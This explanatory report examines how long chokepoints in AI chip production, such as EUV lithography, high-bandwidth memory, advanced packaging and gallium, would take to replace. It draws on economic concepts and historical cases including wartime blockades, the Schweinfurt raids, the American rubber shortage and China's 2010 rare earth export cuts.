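# How fast supply chokepoints in AI chip production can be replaced or routed around

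## How AI chips are made and what it means to replace a supplier

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models run on, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers, but they rely on other companies to manufacture their chips, and those companies depend on others for machines, chemicals and memory. At several points in this chain, one firm or country supplies nearly everything. These points are chokepoints, steps or inputs with so few suppliers that losing them would stop or sharply cut production downstream.

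Governments now use chokepoints against each other. The United States restricts China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and in 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. The harm from such restrictions depends largely on how long the other side needs to find a replacement. That time depends on which production step loses its supplier and on what counts as a replacement.

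### One accelerator, step by step

Making semiconductors can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026).

Engineers first lay out the circuit, which has billions of transistors, using electronic design automation (EDA) software. The software simulates and checks the design and prepares the physical layout for the factory. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate this market. Switching programs is slow even though nobody has to build a factory, because the tools have to fit the libraries of ready-made circuit blocks, the engineers' training and the factory's specifications. Marciniak points out that all of these need approval together. A factory can keep making chips whose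 design is finished, so losing the software has a delayed effect, on the next generation of chips.

The physical chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO of Japan are major wafer producers. In a chip factory, or fab, machines build the circuit in layers. A deposition tool lays down a thin film. A lithography machine then projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and an etching tool removes parts of the film according to that pattern. Other machines clean and inspect the wafer, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. For the finest layers, leading fabs use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA lead in deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection.

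TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most advanced accelerators. Reproducing one of its fabs takes tens of billions of dollars, and according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), it also takes operators with the specialised know-how to tune the process until the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is high enough to be profitable.

The processor then needs memory close beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. Advanced packaging joins the memory stacks and the processor into a module. TSMC's CoWoS is the dominant process for this. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron then build the modules into servers.

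Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared how concentrated these steps are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of suppliers' squared market shares in percent. A step with a single supplier scores 100² = 10,000. The table shows the shares and index values, mostly for 2025 as they stood in July 2026.

| Step or input | Leading suppliers | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
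| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | 90% (five firms) | no index available |
| Wafer-fab equipment, all types | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA and others | 70% (five firms) | no index available |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic chips | TSMC | 92% (Taiwan) | no index available |
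| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium, by country | China | 99% | 9,804 |

Akimitsu leaves small suppliers that the sources lump together out of the squaring, so the packaging figure is 90² and the index is a lower bound. For memory, shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give exactly 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, which is about 2.4 for HBM and 1.2 for packaging. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Many of the shares come from market trackers and analysts, and they change from quarter to quarter. Gallium is a slightly odd entry here because it goes mainly into chips for uses such as radar, telecommunications and electric vehicles, and much less into the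 AI processor itself.

A concentration index can also understate the risk. If five equal firms shared 70% of the wafer-fab equipment market, they would contribute only 980 points, which looks healthy. But a fab cannot use an etching tool to deposit a film. Marciniak calls these suppliers complementary rather than interchangeable. A fab that loses one essential type of machine cannot make up for it with more of the others, so the relevant market is the one for each type of tool.

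The index also doesn't measure how long a supplier would take to replace. Gallium and EUV machines both score near 10,000, yet existing alumina refineries could recover gallium as a by-product by adding a circuit to their plants, while a second EUV supplier would have to develop one of the most complicated machines in industry. *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes judging minerals by "disruption potential" instead, which combines concentration with the lack of substitutes or other suppliers, the size of stockpiles, and the speed at which other producers could start up. This is a better guide to replacement time, but it ranks materials in categories such as high and moderate and doesn't estimate when a replacement would be available.

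### What counts as a replacement

A company that loses a supplier can try substitution, which means finding another supplier, material, process or product that meets the same need. It can also try routing around the restriction, which means getting the restricted item or its services another way, for instance through a third country, from old stocks or by renting computing power abroad. Routing around can work within weeks, but it adds no production capacity anywhere, and whoever imposed the restriction may find the path and close it.

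Chipmakers must test and approve a new material, tool or supplier before using it in production, a process called qualification. If a chemical has to meet extreme purity standards and every customer wants to test it first, a shortage can hold up a fab for a long time, even if the chemical is cheap and another factory has spare capacity to make it. CSIS describes chipmakers as averse to "unvetted" suppliers, and regards this as an important barrier to restoring supply quickly.

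The time needed to replace a supplier can be measured until relief begins, until the full quantity is back, or until cost and quality have also recovered. Suppose a fab loses its photoresist supplier. After nine months it approves a first batch from another supplier. After two and a half years the new supplier can cover the fab's whole need, but its resist is slightly worse, and the share of chips that work falls from 85% to 70%. If a finished wafer costs the same as before, each working chip now costs 85/70 of the old price, or 21% more. The replacement took nine months by the first measure and two and a half years by the second, and it is still incomplete by the third.

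Lower-quality packaging also reduces the number of accelerators made, because a module that fails in packaging wastes its processor and memory. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the cost per accelerator at roughly $900 for the logic die (the processor itself), $1,100 for packaging, and $1,000 for packaging failures (range $420 to $1,700). A substitute packaging line with a 60% yield would therefore get only 60 accelerators from 100 sets of scarce memory.

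### When every input is required

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a producer uses, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If the price of gas rises 10% relative to other inputs and firms respond by using 1% less gas relative to them, σ is 0.1.

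The importance of the elasticity of substitution (σ) became a public issue in Germany in 2022. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024) estimated what an end to Russian energy imports would cost, and the *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022) works through two simple cases in which energy makes up 4% of the economy's inputs. With σ = 1, a 10% cut in energy lowers output by 0.04 × 10%, or 0.4%. With σ = 0, the economy must use inputs in fixed proportions, so the same cut lowers output by the full 10%, which is 25 times as much.

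The zero case in symbols, for a product that needs a₁ units of one input, a₂ of another and so on, and has x₁, x₂ and so on available, is:

output = the smallest of x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, x₃/a₃, …

If there are enough processors for 100 accelerators, enough memory for 60 and enough packaging capacity for 80, only 60 accelerators can be made. Restoring the memory supply raises output only to 80, and it reaches 100 once packaging capacity recovers too. If the replacement efforts run in parallel, the slowest one determines when full output resumes. If one has to wait for another, as when a fab can test a new resist only after a new lithography machine works, their times add up.

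When two supplies in the same chain are cut, the output losses do not add up at first. If memory is already short by 40%, a 20% cut in packaging does not reduce a chipmaker's output further until the memory shortage eases. In *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, Veetil and Vemmarath (2026) found the same pattern for shipping passages. In their model, closing both the Suez Canal and the Bab-el-Mandeb strait does little more damage than closing one of them, because they lie on the same route.

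Bachmann and colleagues reject an elasticity of zero for an economy as a whole because they think it contradicts the evidence. In their calculations, even σ = 0.04 gives results nearer to the σ = 1 case than to the fixed recipe (σ = 0). They also argue that engineers who look at one plant miss how the economy adapts around it. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, argue that substitution is much harder in the short run. A phone maker that loses its chips cannot make up for them by hiring more workers, and they cite several studies that put the elasticity near zero for considerable periods. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) likewise rules out swapping one intermediate input for another in the short term, but accepts that firms can do so once they have adapted their processes.

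The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different time spans and sizes of system. Elliott and Jackson distinguish four time horizons. In the short run, suppliers, prices, labour and technology are all fixed, so everybody gets a smaller delivery. In the medium run, prices move and goods go to the buyers who value them most. After that, workers can change jobs, and finally technology can change. They cite evidence that inputs behave as complements over a quarter and as weak substitutes over a year.

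In the medium run, the effect of a supply loss on AI chips looks very different from one input to another. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the production of advanced logic dies. If half of the advanced logic capacity disappeared, the remainder would still be about four times what these designers used. They could in principle outbid the makers of phones and laptops for it, although contracts and differences between manufacturing processes would slow this. If half of the packaging capacity disappeared, they would have almost no other buyers to outbid.

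### Why a cheap input can stop an expensive product

Most of the materials in a chip are a tiny part of its cost, but losing them could still be a serious problem. Akimitsu explains why with a formula from standard cost theory. If an input accounts for a share θ (theta) of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by θ percent. For a large price rise, the percentage increase in cost is θ times the percentage increase in price, as long as the quantity per chip stays the same.

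Suppose an input makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip. If its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost 0.9% more, which few buyers would notice. If the input became unavailable, output would fall to zero under the scarcest-input rule above, regardless of the input's price.

The B200 accelerator in Epoch AI's breakdown costs $6,400 to produce, so an input that accounts for 0.1% of that cost comes to $6.40 per chip. Reported selling prices are $30,000 to $40,000, so the seller could pay more than 3,000 times the old price for that input and still not lose money on the chip. A chipmaker can therefore outbid nearly every other user of a scarce material, and will if any of it is for sale. But if nobody outside the blocked source produces the material, the chipmaker can't buy it until someone else starts, which may take years.

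Unlike the other chokepoints, memory is both scarce and expensive. By the end of 2025 it made up 63% of spending on AI chip components, according to Epoch AI, so doubling its price would add 63% to the component bill.

Elliott and Jackson extend the argument to whole economies. A 5% loss of productivity in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits costs about $25 billion in the long run, because the world spends 5% more on circuits. In the short run, a 5% shortage prevents the production of 5% of the goods that contain them. They value those goods at about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much. This is an upper limit, because the loss is smaller when firms buy the same part from several suppliers or have competitors that use a different part.

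### How long a gap takes to close

The remaining piece is arithmetic for time. Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues (2017), in *Novel indicators for the quantification of resilience in critical material supply chains*, who studied rare earths after China's export cut of 2010, described each response to a shortage by three numbers. The time lag is the time from the loss of supply to the first measurable relief, including the time people need to decide on a response. The ramp rate (they say response speed) is how much of the lost supply the response makes up per year once it has started. The ceiling is the most it can ever make up. Their numbers lead to a rule of thumb:

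time to close the gap ≈ time lag + shortfall ÷ combined ramp rates

Say a group of fabs loses 30% of its normal supply of a chemical. A new supplier needs a year to start and then adds 12 percentage points of normal supply each year. The fabs also change their recipe to use less of the chemical, which starts to help after six months and then saves 8 points each year. Using the longer lag of one year, the rule gives 1 + 30/(12 + 8), or two and a half years.

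The rule is rough, partly because each response has its own lag and ceiling. Suppose the new recipe can save at most 10 of the 30 missing points. It reaches that limit after 21 months, and the new supplier has to close the rest of the gap alone, which takes until about 32 months after the cut. If the new supplier could cover at most 15 points, the two together would cover only 25, and the gap would never close unless someone found another response or made fewer chips.

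Stocks reduce the production lost during a supply gap but don't shorten the gap. If fabs draw on a stock only to fill the gap, three months' worth of normal use lasts ten months at a shortfall of 30%. In the example, the total shortfall from the day of the cut until the gap closes equals a little under six months of normal use, so fabs holding that much at the start could have kept running throughout. The stocks have to exist before the cut, because buyers who start hoarding afterward add to demand and widen the gap, as Sprecher and colleagues saw happen with rare earths.

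Growing demand has the same effect, but more slowly. If the fabs in the example needed 10 points more of the chemical every year, the gap would grow from 30 points to 40 during the one-year lag. Half of the combined ramp rate of 20 points a year would then go to meeting new demand, so closing the gap after the lag would take four years instead of one and a half. The market for AI chips is growing extremely fast. The computing power used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months, according to earlier research cited by Akimitsu.

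Suppliers' ramp rates also cannot always be added together. If two new chemical suppliers are waiting for the same purification equipment, they can start only as fast as it arrives. A new plant's output also seldom grows at a constant rate, because yields are poor at the start and improve with practice. For a machine that only one company knows how to build, the lag takes up almost all of the time, so the division in the second half of the rule hardly affects the answer.

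Finally, the responses depend on the shortage lasting. Mines, recipes and second suppliers that are profitable at crisis prices may stop being profitable when prices fall, and the ramp-up then stops well below its ceiling. Rare earth prices stayed high only for a limited time after 2010, so Sprecher and colleagues caution that their case cannot show how large the responses would have become under a more permanent cut.

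## Blockade and rubber in the two world wars

Early in the twentieth century, many writers and naval planners assumed that an industrial economy had no substitutes for its essential inputs, so losing one would bring it to a halt. The Polish financier Jan Bloch warned Britain in 1899 that a single enemy cruiser on one of its great trade routes would endanger it more than a lost battle. In 1910 the writer Norman Angell expected factories to close and workers' families to fall into poverty if a country lost its foreign materials and customers. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025), a survey of three centuries of blockades and sanctions, describes how governments acted on such beliefs. In the 1860s the Confederate states held back their cotton because they thought Britain could not manage without it. In 1917 German naval leaders thought submarines could starve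 Britain into surrender within six months.

American air planners in the Second World War used a more refined version of the idea. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, trace this version to Wassily Leontief, an economist who had charted how much each industry buys from the others. The planners looked for the intermediate goods that the widest range of war industries needed, and their main choices included ball bearings and synthetic oil.

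### Food under blockade

Britain fed its people adequately throughout the First World War and Germany did not (Broadberry and Vonyó 2025, *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*). Britain had looked much easier to starve, because before 1914 its farms supplied only 35% of the calories it needed, while German farms supplied 80% of Germany's.

The German navy estimated that it could sink up to 600,000 tons of shipping a month and that this would drive Britain out of the war in six months. From 1 February 1917 its submarines sank merchant ships without warning, and in April they sank more than 850,000 tons. In May, about three months after the campaign began, the Royal Navy made its first effective response when it started to gather merchant ships into convoys protected by destroyers. The Admiralty was sceptical and had agreed to try convoys only under pressure from the prime minister,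 David Lloyd George. By September monthly losses were below 300,000 tons. Of the 16,693 ships that sailed in convoy up to November 1918, submarines sank only 102 while they were in convoy.

Britain also got more out of the ships it had left. It bought more from North America, which was closer than Australia or Argentina, and the region's share of British imports rose from 25% in 1914 to 49% in 1918. Part of that rise replaced trade with Germany and Belgium. Extra dockers unloaded the ships faster. Firms put off new buildings, which saved bulky imports of timber and steel. Total imports fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917.

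Growing more food at home took longer. From the winter of 1916–17 the government pushed farmers to plough up pasture, because an acre of grain or potatoes yields more calories than the livestock that graze it. In return, it guaranteed minimum prices. The 1918 harvest brought in 49% more wheat and 20% more potatoes than the 1917 harvest. But it came about a year and a half after the submarine campaign began, so farming alone could not have saved Britain within the six months the German navy had allowed for defeating it.

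Food consumption for a man doing average work fell from 3,442 calories a day before the war to 3,320 in 1917, a drop of less than 4% that left him just above the estimated requirement of 3,300. But the diet became duller, and by 1918 people got 45% fewer calories from butchers' meat than before the war, 36% fewer from sugar and 13% more from flour.

Germany tried again to blockade Britain in the Second World War, and Britain responded in much the same way. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first nine months, but Harrison and Voth find that calories per person stayed essentially constant. The government rationed meat, sugar and other luxuries, but never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war. Civilians went short of clothing, fuel and household goods.

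The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War took three years to cut German imports by 61%, partly because Germany could still get goods through its neutral neighbours. Denmark sent about 30% of its exports to Germany before the war and 59% in 1916. These supplies fell after the United States entered the war in April 1917 and restricted its own sales to the neutrals. American exports to Denmark were worth $56 million in the year to June 1916 and $5 million in the year to June 1918. German industry replaced some of the lost materials. Chemists had developed the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia just before the war, and it became crucial for fertiliser and explosives. New mines and scrap collections eased the shortage of metals.

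Germany went hungry mostly for reasons other than the blockade. The army took men and horses from the farms, the munitions industry took nitrates that farmers needed as fertiliser, and price controls drove farmers to the black market. An official campaign killed nine million pigs by April 1915 to save grain, and the authorities realised only later that the pigs had also supplied manure. The ration fell to 1,100 calories a day in the summer of 1917, and by 1918 farm output was 40% below its pre-war level.

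Broadberry and Vonyó estimate that the blockade caused about 28% of the fall in German food consumption. Home production had supplied 80% of the food and fell by 40%, which removed 32 points of pre-war consumption. Imports had supplied 20% and fell by 61%, which removed 12.2 points of the 44.2-point total loss. The calculation applies the fall in all imports to food, although grain imports fell faster. But even if food imports had stopped completely, the blockade's share would have been only 20/52, or 38%. The blockade probably also caused some of the fertiliser shortage, since synthetic ammonia was replacing imports, and the estimate leaves that out.

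### The ball-bearing raids

Plants around the German town of Schweinfurt made about half of the country's bearings, which engines, vehicles and aircraft all need. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the plants. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), their output in September was only 35% of its earlier level. Germany had therefore lost about a third of its supply (65% of one half). A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

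German manufacturers first drew on their large stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing wherever they could. The government gave one official unlimited priority over men and materials, and he scattered production among smaller plants. The bombs had done much less damage to the machine tools than to the buildings, so many of the tools could be used again. By autumn 1944, about a year after the first raid, bearing production had returned to its old level despite further attacks. Stocks and redesign covered the gap while the plants recovered, and the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production at any point.

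Harrison and Voth report that Germany relocated 4,100 factories of all kinds in the year to November 1944, which used more than 70% of the available construction materials. The smaller plants lost economies of scale and had to carry larger stocks. They also depended more on the railways, which the Allies bombed heavily in 1944. German sources put the resulting loss at up to half of potential Messerschmitt fighter output from the summer of 1943 to early 1944.

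### Essential uses instead of essential goods

The American economist Mancur Olson built a general argument on these cases in a 1962 article on the ball-bearing raids and a 1963 book on Britain's wartime food supply.

Olson started from the fact that any commodity has many uses, some much more important than others. Grain, for example, is used for bread, cattle feed and beer. He therefore applied the word "essential" only to particular uses of grain, not to grain itself.

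When supply shrinks, a working market or a competent government cuts the least valuable uses first. Before the shortage, buyers had already divided their spending so that the last dollar spent on food was worth about as much to them as the last dollar spent on anything else. Losing a little food therefore does about as much harm as losing the same dollar value of any other product.

Olson's next premise was that people can usually meet the remaining, essential uses in more than one way. Bread can replace meat, and a plain bearing can often replace a ball bearing. If no available substitute works, people can move labour, land and machinery out of less important work to produce the missing good or a new substitute.

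If all of this is true, losing a commodity uses up roughly the resources a country needs to rearrange production around the gap. That may be a lot, but the economy doesn't stop. A VoxEU column on Olson's work explains that he objected to choosing bombing targets with Leontief's method because it assumes inputs are used in fixed proportions. That assumption rules out substitution, which leads to the prediction that one missing input will cripple the economy.

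Olson accepted that the argument holds only if the economy is rich enough to have many inessential uses and the interruption is partial, so that enough remains for the essential ones. Britain met both conditions. Some countries that entered the Second World War almost self-sufficient in food fed their people worse than Britain did, because they were poorer and had fewer luxuries to give up, or because their markets were too fragmented to move food where it was needed. The premise about the last dollar also holds only for small losses. As a cut deepens, each further ton comes out of a more valuable use, and eventually only essential uses are left.

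Germany depended heavily on 13 synthetic-fuel plants, which made about 310,000 tons a month before the Allies began bombing them in May 1944. In September they made 17,000 tons. The government used as many as 350,000 men to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants, but they were too large and complex to scatter easily. Leuna, the largest, was running again about ten days after the first raid, but the Allies bombed it 22 times in all, and it averaged 9% of capacity until the end of the war. Oil had been scarce from the beginning, so there was little waste to cut, and the accumulated stocks were practically gone after six months. German commanders counted on capturing Allied fuel for their December 1944 offensive.

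In the three centuries of cases Broadberry and Harrison survey, countermeasures always weakened an economic attack, but their costs built up over time. At first a country can live off its stocks and give up luxuries. Once these are gone, each further round of substitution costs more. Governments usually pass this cost on to civilians, which works until civilians have little left to give up, as happened in Germany in 1944. None of the cases shows quick success for the attacker, and economic pressure generally worked only alongside fighting or a credible threat of it. However, collapse coincided with military defeat, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of the damage came from the economic attack.

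The survey also found that preparing for a blockade could leave a country more exposed to the loss of its remaining imports. In the 1930s Germany, Italy and Japan stopped importing goods they could do without or easily make at home. Most of what they still imported was material they could not produce at any price, such as oil and high-quality iron ore, so each lost shipload did more harm than before.

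Governments under economic attack could also escalate. Japan went to war with the United States in December 1941, after American sanctions threatened its supplies of oil and iron. Within three months it controlled most of the world's rubber.

### The American rubber shortage

When Singapore fell in February 1942, the United States lost 97% of its supply of natural rubber. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, calls this the gravest supply disruption that enemies inflicted on the American economy during the war. About 70% of the rubber went into tyres, for which no satisfactory substitute existed. Africa, South America and Mexico could still supply only enough each year to cover two weeks of American consumption.

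The national stockpile peaked at 634,152 long tons in April 1942, when the last ships from Asia had arrived (a long ton is 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms). Americans had used about 781,000 tons in 1941, so at that rate the stock would have lasted less than ten months.

The US Army and Navy Munitions Board discussed synthetic rubber with Standard Oil of New Jersey during 1939, and by November 1940 a programme had a basic design. Its funding depended on Jesse Jones, who ran the federal government's lending agencies. In February 1941 Jones cancelled the programme, arguing that the country already had enough rubber for three years. After protests he offered each of the four big rubber companies money for a small demonstration plant, but he offered nothing for producing butadiene, a gas that makes up three quarters of the main wartime synthetic rubber. The other quarter is styrene, which chemical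 companies already made. American companies had little experience of making butadiene because it had no other commercial use. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nobody had started to build a butadiene plant.

Jones was also slow to buy natural rubber. The government's buying company would pay no more than 18.5 cents a pound, and Jones waited for the price to fall. In the summer of 1941 the navy wanted ships to unload in San Francisco so that they could return to Asia sooner. Jones refused to pay for rail transport across the country, so the ships went on through the Panama Canal to New York. Officials had raised the stockpile target to 1.2 million tons in June 1941, but the country never got much beyond half of that.

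Other sources of natural rubber were little help. The United States signed agreements with 26 Latin American governments for all the rubber they could spare, but received only 32,800 of the 120,000 tons that planners expected in 1944. Rubber trees take six or seven years to mature, and a leaf blight had already ruined Henry Ford's plantations in Brazil. Congress also paid for the planting of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but guayule needs four years to grow. Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, had proposed a guayule subsidy in 1930, but nothing came of it. Farmers eventually ploughed under most of the wartime crop before it had yielded much.

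The country coped with the shortage mainly by using less rubber. Consumption of rubber from all sources fell to about 394,000 tons in 1942, half the level of the year before. It recovered to 489,000 in 1943 and 711,000 in 1944, still 9% below 1941. To save tyres, the government imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and rationed petrol nationwide, even though the country as a whole had plenty of it.

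Builders completed the first butadiene plant in April 1943, 14 months after the fall of Singapore and 29 months after the programme's basic design was ready. If Americans had kept using rubber at their 1941 rate, the stockpile would have run out about two months before then.

### The quick route and the cheap route

Manufacturers could make butadiene from petroleum or alcohol. Standard Oil had designed the programme around petroleum, which promised cheaper rubber in the long run and a postwar market for the company's refinery by-products. But the process was untested at scale, and the plants needed complicated engineering and large amounts of scarce equipment, including valves, pumps and heat exchangers. Aviation fuel production also competed for the same feedstock. The three largest petroleum-based plants started production only in 1944, and they consistently ran below their rated capacity.

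The government had added alcohol plants to the programme only in 1942. They were simpler than petroleum plants and needed less capital, and farm surpluses from the Depression had left grain to spare for alcohol. All three big alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. By the end of June 1944 the whole programme had made 425,360 tons of butadiene, of which 321,370 tons (76%) came from alcohol. Petroleum had the lower long-run cost, but Field argues that a programme based on alcohol from the start would have been faster and cheaper for the war, and doubts that the United States needed petroleum-based butadiene to win it.

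Synthetic rubber also could not fully replace natural rubber. It heats up more when it bends and is less sticky, so manufacturers had to blend in natural rubber for almost every product. In 1942, experts told the committee reviewing the programme that natural rubber would have to make up only 10% of the total. By the end of the war the share was about 30%, and for truck and aircraft tyres it was often 100%. At 30%, a ton of natural rubber was enough for only 3.3 tons of finished mixture, rather than the 10 tons the experts' estimate implied.

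By 1944 the shortage had therefore moved from synthetic to natural rubber. Unusable synthetic rubber piled up while the stock of natural rubber shrank to 93,650 tons by the end of the year. In 1945 the War Production Board, which directed American war industry, forecast that natural rubber would run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan. The mixtures also took up to a third more labour to process. From January to August 1944 the factories had too little mixing machinery to process all the available rubber, and later they ran short of workers and carbon black, a filler that makes tyres last longer.

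The effect of the rubber shortage on the fighting is less certain. Field argues that a lack of rubber probably made an invasion of France impossible in 1943. Consumption rose by 222,000 tons between 1943 and 1944, which Field takes as a rough measure of what the invasion needed. The entire stock of natural rubber at the end of 1943 was about 140,000 tons, which would have left a shortfall of more than 80,000 tons. But consumption may have risen partly because synthetic rubber had become available for other uses. A shortage of landing craft was also an obstacle to an earlier invasion. The official in charge of the rubber programme said in November 1945 that a lack of rubber had not delayed any military operation, which Field disputes.

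### What a larger stockpile would have cost

The synthetic programme produced about 3 billion pounds (1.34 million long tons) of rubber during the war. Field compares the programme's cost with that of buying the same weight of natural rubber in advance.

| Item | Larger stockpile, $ million | Synthetic programme, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion pounds of rubber at 20 cents | 600 | |
| Moving 1.34 million tons in and out of warehouses at $120 a ton | 160 | |
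| Storage over four years | 20 | |
| Building 51 plants | | 700 |
| Running them for two years at $2 million a day | | 1,460 |
| Total | 780 | 2,160 |

On these figures the stockpile would have saved about $1.4 billion. It would also have been available in 1942 and 1943, when the shortage was worst, and manufacturers could have used it without the extra labour that synthetic mixtures required.

The estimate assumes that the price would have stayed at 20 cents a pound. Jones argued after the war that even a small increase in his bids would have led growers to hold back rubber in the hope of a better price. Field replies that the plantations had a lot of spare capacity because a cartel was limiting exports, and that Jones could have threatened the cartel with synthetic rubber. The stockpile would have saved money even if the price had risen considerably. If only the extra rubber had become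 more expensive, the stockpile would have stayed cheaper up to 66 cents a pound. If the United States had also paid the higher price on a year of ordinary imports at the 1941 level, the limit would have been about 46 cents, more than double the actual price.

The quantity is a bigger problem than the price. An extra 1.34 million tons is more than the United States imported in 1941, and together with the actual stock it would have covered two and a half years of consumption at the 1941 rate. Buying it over 1939 to 1941 would have meant shipping about 450,000 additional tons a year, and ships were already very short in 1941. Stored rubber also deteriorates, with a recommended shelf life of three to five years, so the warehouses would have had to release the oldest rubber to manufacturers and replace it.

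Field's comparison also assumes that war was certain, whereas a government in 1939 had to pay for a stockpile without knowing whether it would need one. If the rubber had been worthless in peacetime, the stockpile would have been the cheaper choice only if the chance of a cut-off was above 780/2,160, or 36%. But the government could have used the rubber in place of later imports and recovered most of the purchase price. It would then have lost little more than the $180 million for warehousing, and the stockpile would have been worth buying if the chance of a cut-off was above about 12%. Including interest would raise both thresholds, while including the damage during the 14 months before synthetic production began would lower them. Since many officials expected war with Japan to cut off the rubber, the case for a larger stockpile was strong even without hindsight.

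Synthetic rubber plants could keep producing after a stockpile would have run out, an advantage the table does not include. The American synthetic rubber industry continued after the war. A stockpile works best when the interruption is likely to be short, or when it only has to last until new plants can take over.

### Why rubber was harder to replace

Britain lost only part of its imported food, and Germany lost about a third of its ball bearings for a few months. Both could cut many less important uses, and both already knew how to make more of what they had lost, starting with existing farms and undamaged machine tools. The United States lost almost all of its natural rubber, most of which went into tyres, and the replacement depended on an ingredient that nobody there had made on a large scale.

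American bombers closed the German synthetic rubber plant at Hüls in June 1943. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, it was back to 72% of its output after three months and to full output after seven. Germany had built up its synthetic rubber industry before the war, so Hüls needed only repairs. The United States had far greater industrial resources but took twice as long to complete its first butadiene plant.

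Japan cut off most of America's usual supply of tin ore in the same campaign that cut off its rubber. Bolivia could sell more ore, and the US government built a smelter in Texas to process it. Households and factories collected scrap tin, which is easier to recycle than old tyres, and food companies switched from cans to glass. The tin shortage never threatened the war effort as the rubber shortage did. Both materials were important to the war and came from the same region, but tin was easier to replace because it had other suppliers and adequate substitutes, while rubber had hardly any.

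The United States still needed natural rubber after the Second World War. When the Korean War began in 1950, the country rushed to buy it even though it had a large synthetic rubber industry and all the raw materials for that industry. A 2024 MITRE Corporation report for the Department of Homeland Security, which Field cites, advised the government to consider a national stockpile of natural rubber, because synthetic rubber still cannot replace it in aircraft and heavy truck tyres.

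## Rare earths after China's 2010 export cut

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, mostly in small quantities, for their magnetic, optical and catalytic properties. They are used in wind turbines, car motors, medical scanners, missile guidance systems and oil refining. One of the most important products made from them is the neodymium-iron-boron magnet, a very strong permanent magnet. Makers often add dysprosium, a scarcer rare earth, to keep the magnet working at high temperatures.

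Most rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but they are hard to separate because several occur in the same ore and react almost identically. The ore often contains radioactive thorium. Until the mid-1980s most supply came from the Mountain Pass mine in California. China then expanded with the help of low wages, lax environmental rules and tax refunds for exporters. Its output rose from 16,000 tons in 1990 to 73,000 in 2000, while output in the rest of the world fell from 44,000 to 16,000 tons. Mountain Pass stopped producing in 2002. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger et al., 2025) puts China's share of world mining in 2009 at 98%.

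### The quota and the stopped shipments

In July 2010 the Chinese government cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. That left just over 30,000 tons for the whole of 2010, 40% less than in 2009. The government cited pollution and illegal mining, but a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later concluded that the purpose was industrial policy. A quota makes rare earths cheaper for manufacturers in China than for their competitors abroad.

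The investment firm Dacha Capital estimated that exporters had used only 53% of China's 2009 rare earth quota, or about 26,500 of 50,000 tons. The reduced 2010 quota was therefore still slightly above the previous year's legal exports, but it left exporters almost no room to increase shipments.

On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan arrested the captain. On 21 September, two days after Japan extended his detention, Japanese companies began reporting that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Chinese customs offices started clearing some shipments a few days later, but delays lasted until mid-November and also affected some cargoes for Europe and the United States.

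Chinese officials denied there was an embargo, and researchers have disagreed ever since about whether there was one. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, believe there was one in practice. They point to a Japanese government survey in which all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. Traders at the time did not expect exporters to run out of quota before late October, so the quota alone cannot explain a stoppage in September. In 2012 China's *People's Daily* more or less admitted that China had halted shipments.

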